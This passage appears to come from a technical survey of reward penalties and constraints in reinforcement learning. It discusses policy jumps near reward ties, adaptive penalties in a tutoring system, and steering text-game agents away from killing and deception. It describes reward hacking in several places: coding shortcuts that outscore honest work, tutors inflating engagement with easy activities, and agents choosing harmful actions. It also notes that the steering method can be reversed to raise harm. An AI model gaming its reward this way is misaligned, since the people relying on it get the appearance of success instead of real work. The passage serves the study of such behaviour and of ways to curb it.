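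Group-relative training is one possible explanation. Suppose a group contains three valid diagrams, with rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and one invalid output. If the invalid output gets 0, the best diagram's advantage is 0.28 higher than that of the other valid ones, after dividing by the standard deviation. If it gets −1, the standard deviation is larger and the difference shrinks to 0.13. The penalty therefore weakens the push towards the best valid diagram, which might delay the move to a template. This doesn't explain why Llama was unaffected.

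Training runs also vary by chance. Rombach and colleagues trained each model a second time with a separately programmed version of the same penalised reward. Qwen's two penalised runs differed by 0.012, far less than the difference of 0.138 between its runs with and without the penalty. Llama's two penalised runs differed by 0.057, so chance variation could easily have hidden a modest effect of the penalty on that model.

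### Small changes and sudden jumps

A very small penalty can completely change a learner's behaviour if two actions are equally good. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains this by separating the values of actions from the choice between them. If no reward changes by more than δ, no action's value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. So an action remains the best if its value exceeds every other action's by more than twice that amount. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough.

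If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best action. A policy that always takes the best action may then switch from one to the other. In the two-route example, this happens as the penalty passes 2.

Xu argues that ties are common in language models because many different answers can earn the same reward. If a long answer and a short one are equally accurate, a slight penalty on length makes the short one best. The same reasoning may explain why a model's style sometimes changes abruptly after a minor adjustment to its reward. A designer can cause such changes deliberately or by accident.

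Some of the penalties in this section needed to be larger than others, partly because breaking some rules gains the model more reward. When a rule has no effect on success, breaking it earns the same reward as obeying it, so in theory any penalty is enough. A coding shortcut on a problem that the model can't solve earns 1 more than honest work, so the penalty has to exceed 1.

Xu's result concerns the best policy for a given reward, which a model in training approaches gradually. Many training methods also add a bonus for unpredictability (entropy regularisation), which makes the model choose actions by softmax. Xu proves that this makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, though it also means sometimes taking worse actions. Suppose two actions are equally good and the designer puts a penalty of 0.01 on one. A strict maximiser never takes the penalised action again. A softmax learner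 still takes it 49.8% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 27% of the time at a temperature of 0.01.

### Fixed and adjusted penalties

A designer who doesn't know the reward gap can set a limit on violations and adjust the penalty until the agent meets it. Overman and Bayati's rule for a running system can also work in training. After each round, the designer changes the penalty in proportion to the difference between the violation rate and the limit, but never lets it fall below zero.

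Suppose the softmax learner from the two-route example may take the short route at most 10% of the time. The penalty starts at zero and rises until it reaches about 4.2, where the learner takes that route 10% of the time. The designer doesn't need to know that the reward gap is 2. If the gap later grew to 5, the learner would take the short route 69% of the time under a fixed penalty of 4.2. An adjusted penalty would rise to about 7.2 and bring that share back down to 10%.

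A strict maximiser switches routes at a penalty of 2, so the penalty hovers around that value. The learner then breaks the rule about one time in ten. This meets the limit on average, but would be unacceptable for an action that must never happen. If the designer sets the limit to zero, the penalty never falls and stops rising only when the violations stop.

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) used adjusted penalties in a tutoring system. The base reward was student engagement, which a tutor can increase with easy activities that teach very little. The paper set limits on lack of progress, undemanding work and engagement without learning, each at a fraction of what an unrestricted tutor would produce. The system also withheld a topic until the student had mastered all its prerequisites, so a student weak in algebra wouldn't get calculus exercises.

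On data from two real tutoring platforms, students' average gain in mastery per session was 18% and 54% higher with Olukola and Rahimi's system than with the alternatives. A tutor with fixed reward shaping did no better than an unrestricted one. These results favour adjusted limits over fixed penalties, but the system also removed some actions altogether, which alone might account for much of the improvement.

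### Changing the action probabilities instead

A designer who controls what the agent executes can leave the reward alone. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents that had already learned to score points in text adventure games and changed their choices during play. Classifiers estimated how likely each available action was to involve harm such as killing or deception, and turned these estimates into a second set of probabilities that favoured harmless actions. The agent then chose according to the mixture

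(1 − α) × its own probabilities + α × the classifier's probabilities.

If the agent would take an action 90% of the time and the classifier gives it 5%, then with α = 0.5 the agent takes it 47.5% of the time, regardless of the reward gap.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared this with an agent penalised during training for harmful actions. Violation scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

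| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalised during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |

The penalty in training gave the better trade-off overall. It removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points, while adjustment during play with α = 0.5 removed slightly more violations but kept only 53%. At α = 1, what the agent had learned about the game no longer affected its actions, and it scored no better than chance.

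Adjustment during play did better against particular kinds of harm. Each adjusted agent targeted one kind, and the table averages over them. With α = 1, the agent that targeted killing scored 50 for killing, while the agent penalised in training scored 102. For deception, the scores were 65 and 98.

The method needs no retraining, and setting α back to 0 restores the original agent at once, because what it learned about the game never changed. The method can also favour harmful actions. When Mujtaba and colleagues used it this way on agents that had been penalised in training, deception and killing rose almost to the levels of agents that had never received a penalty.
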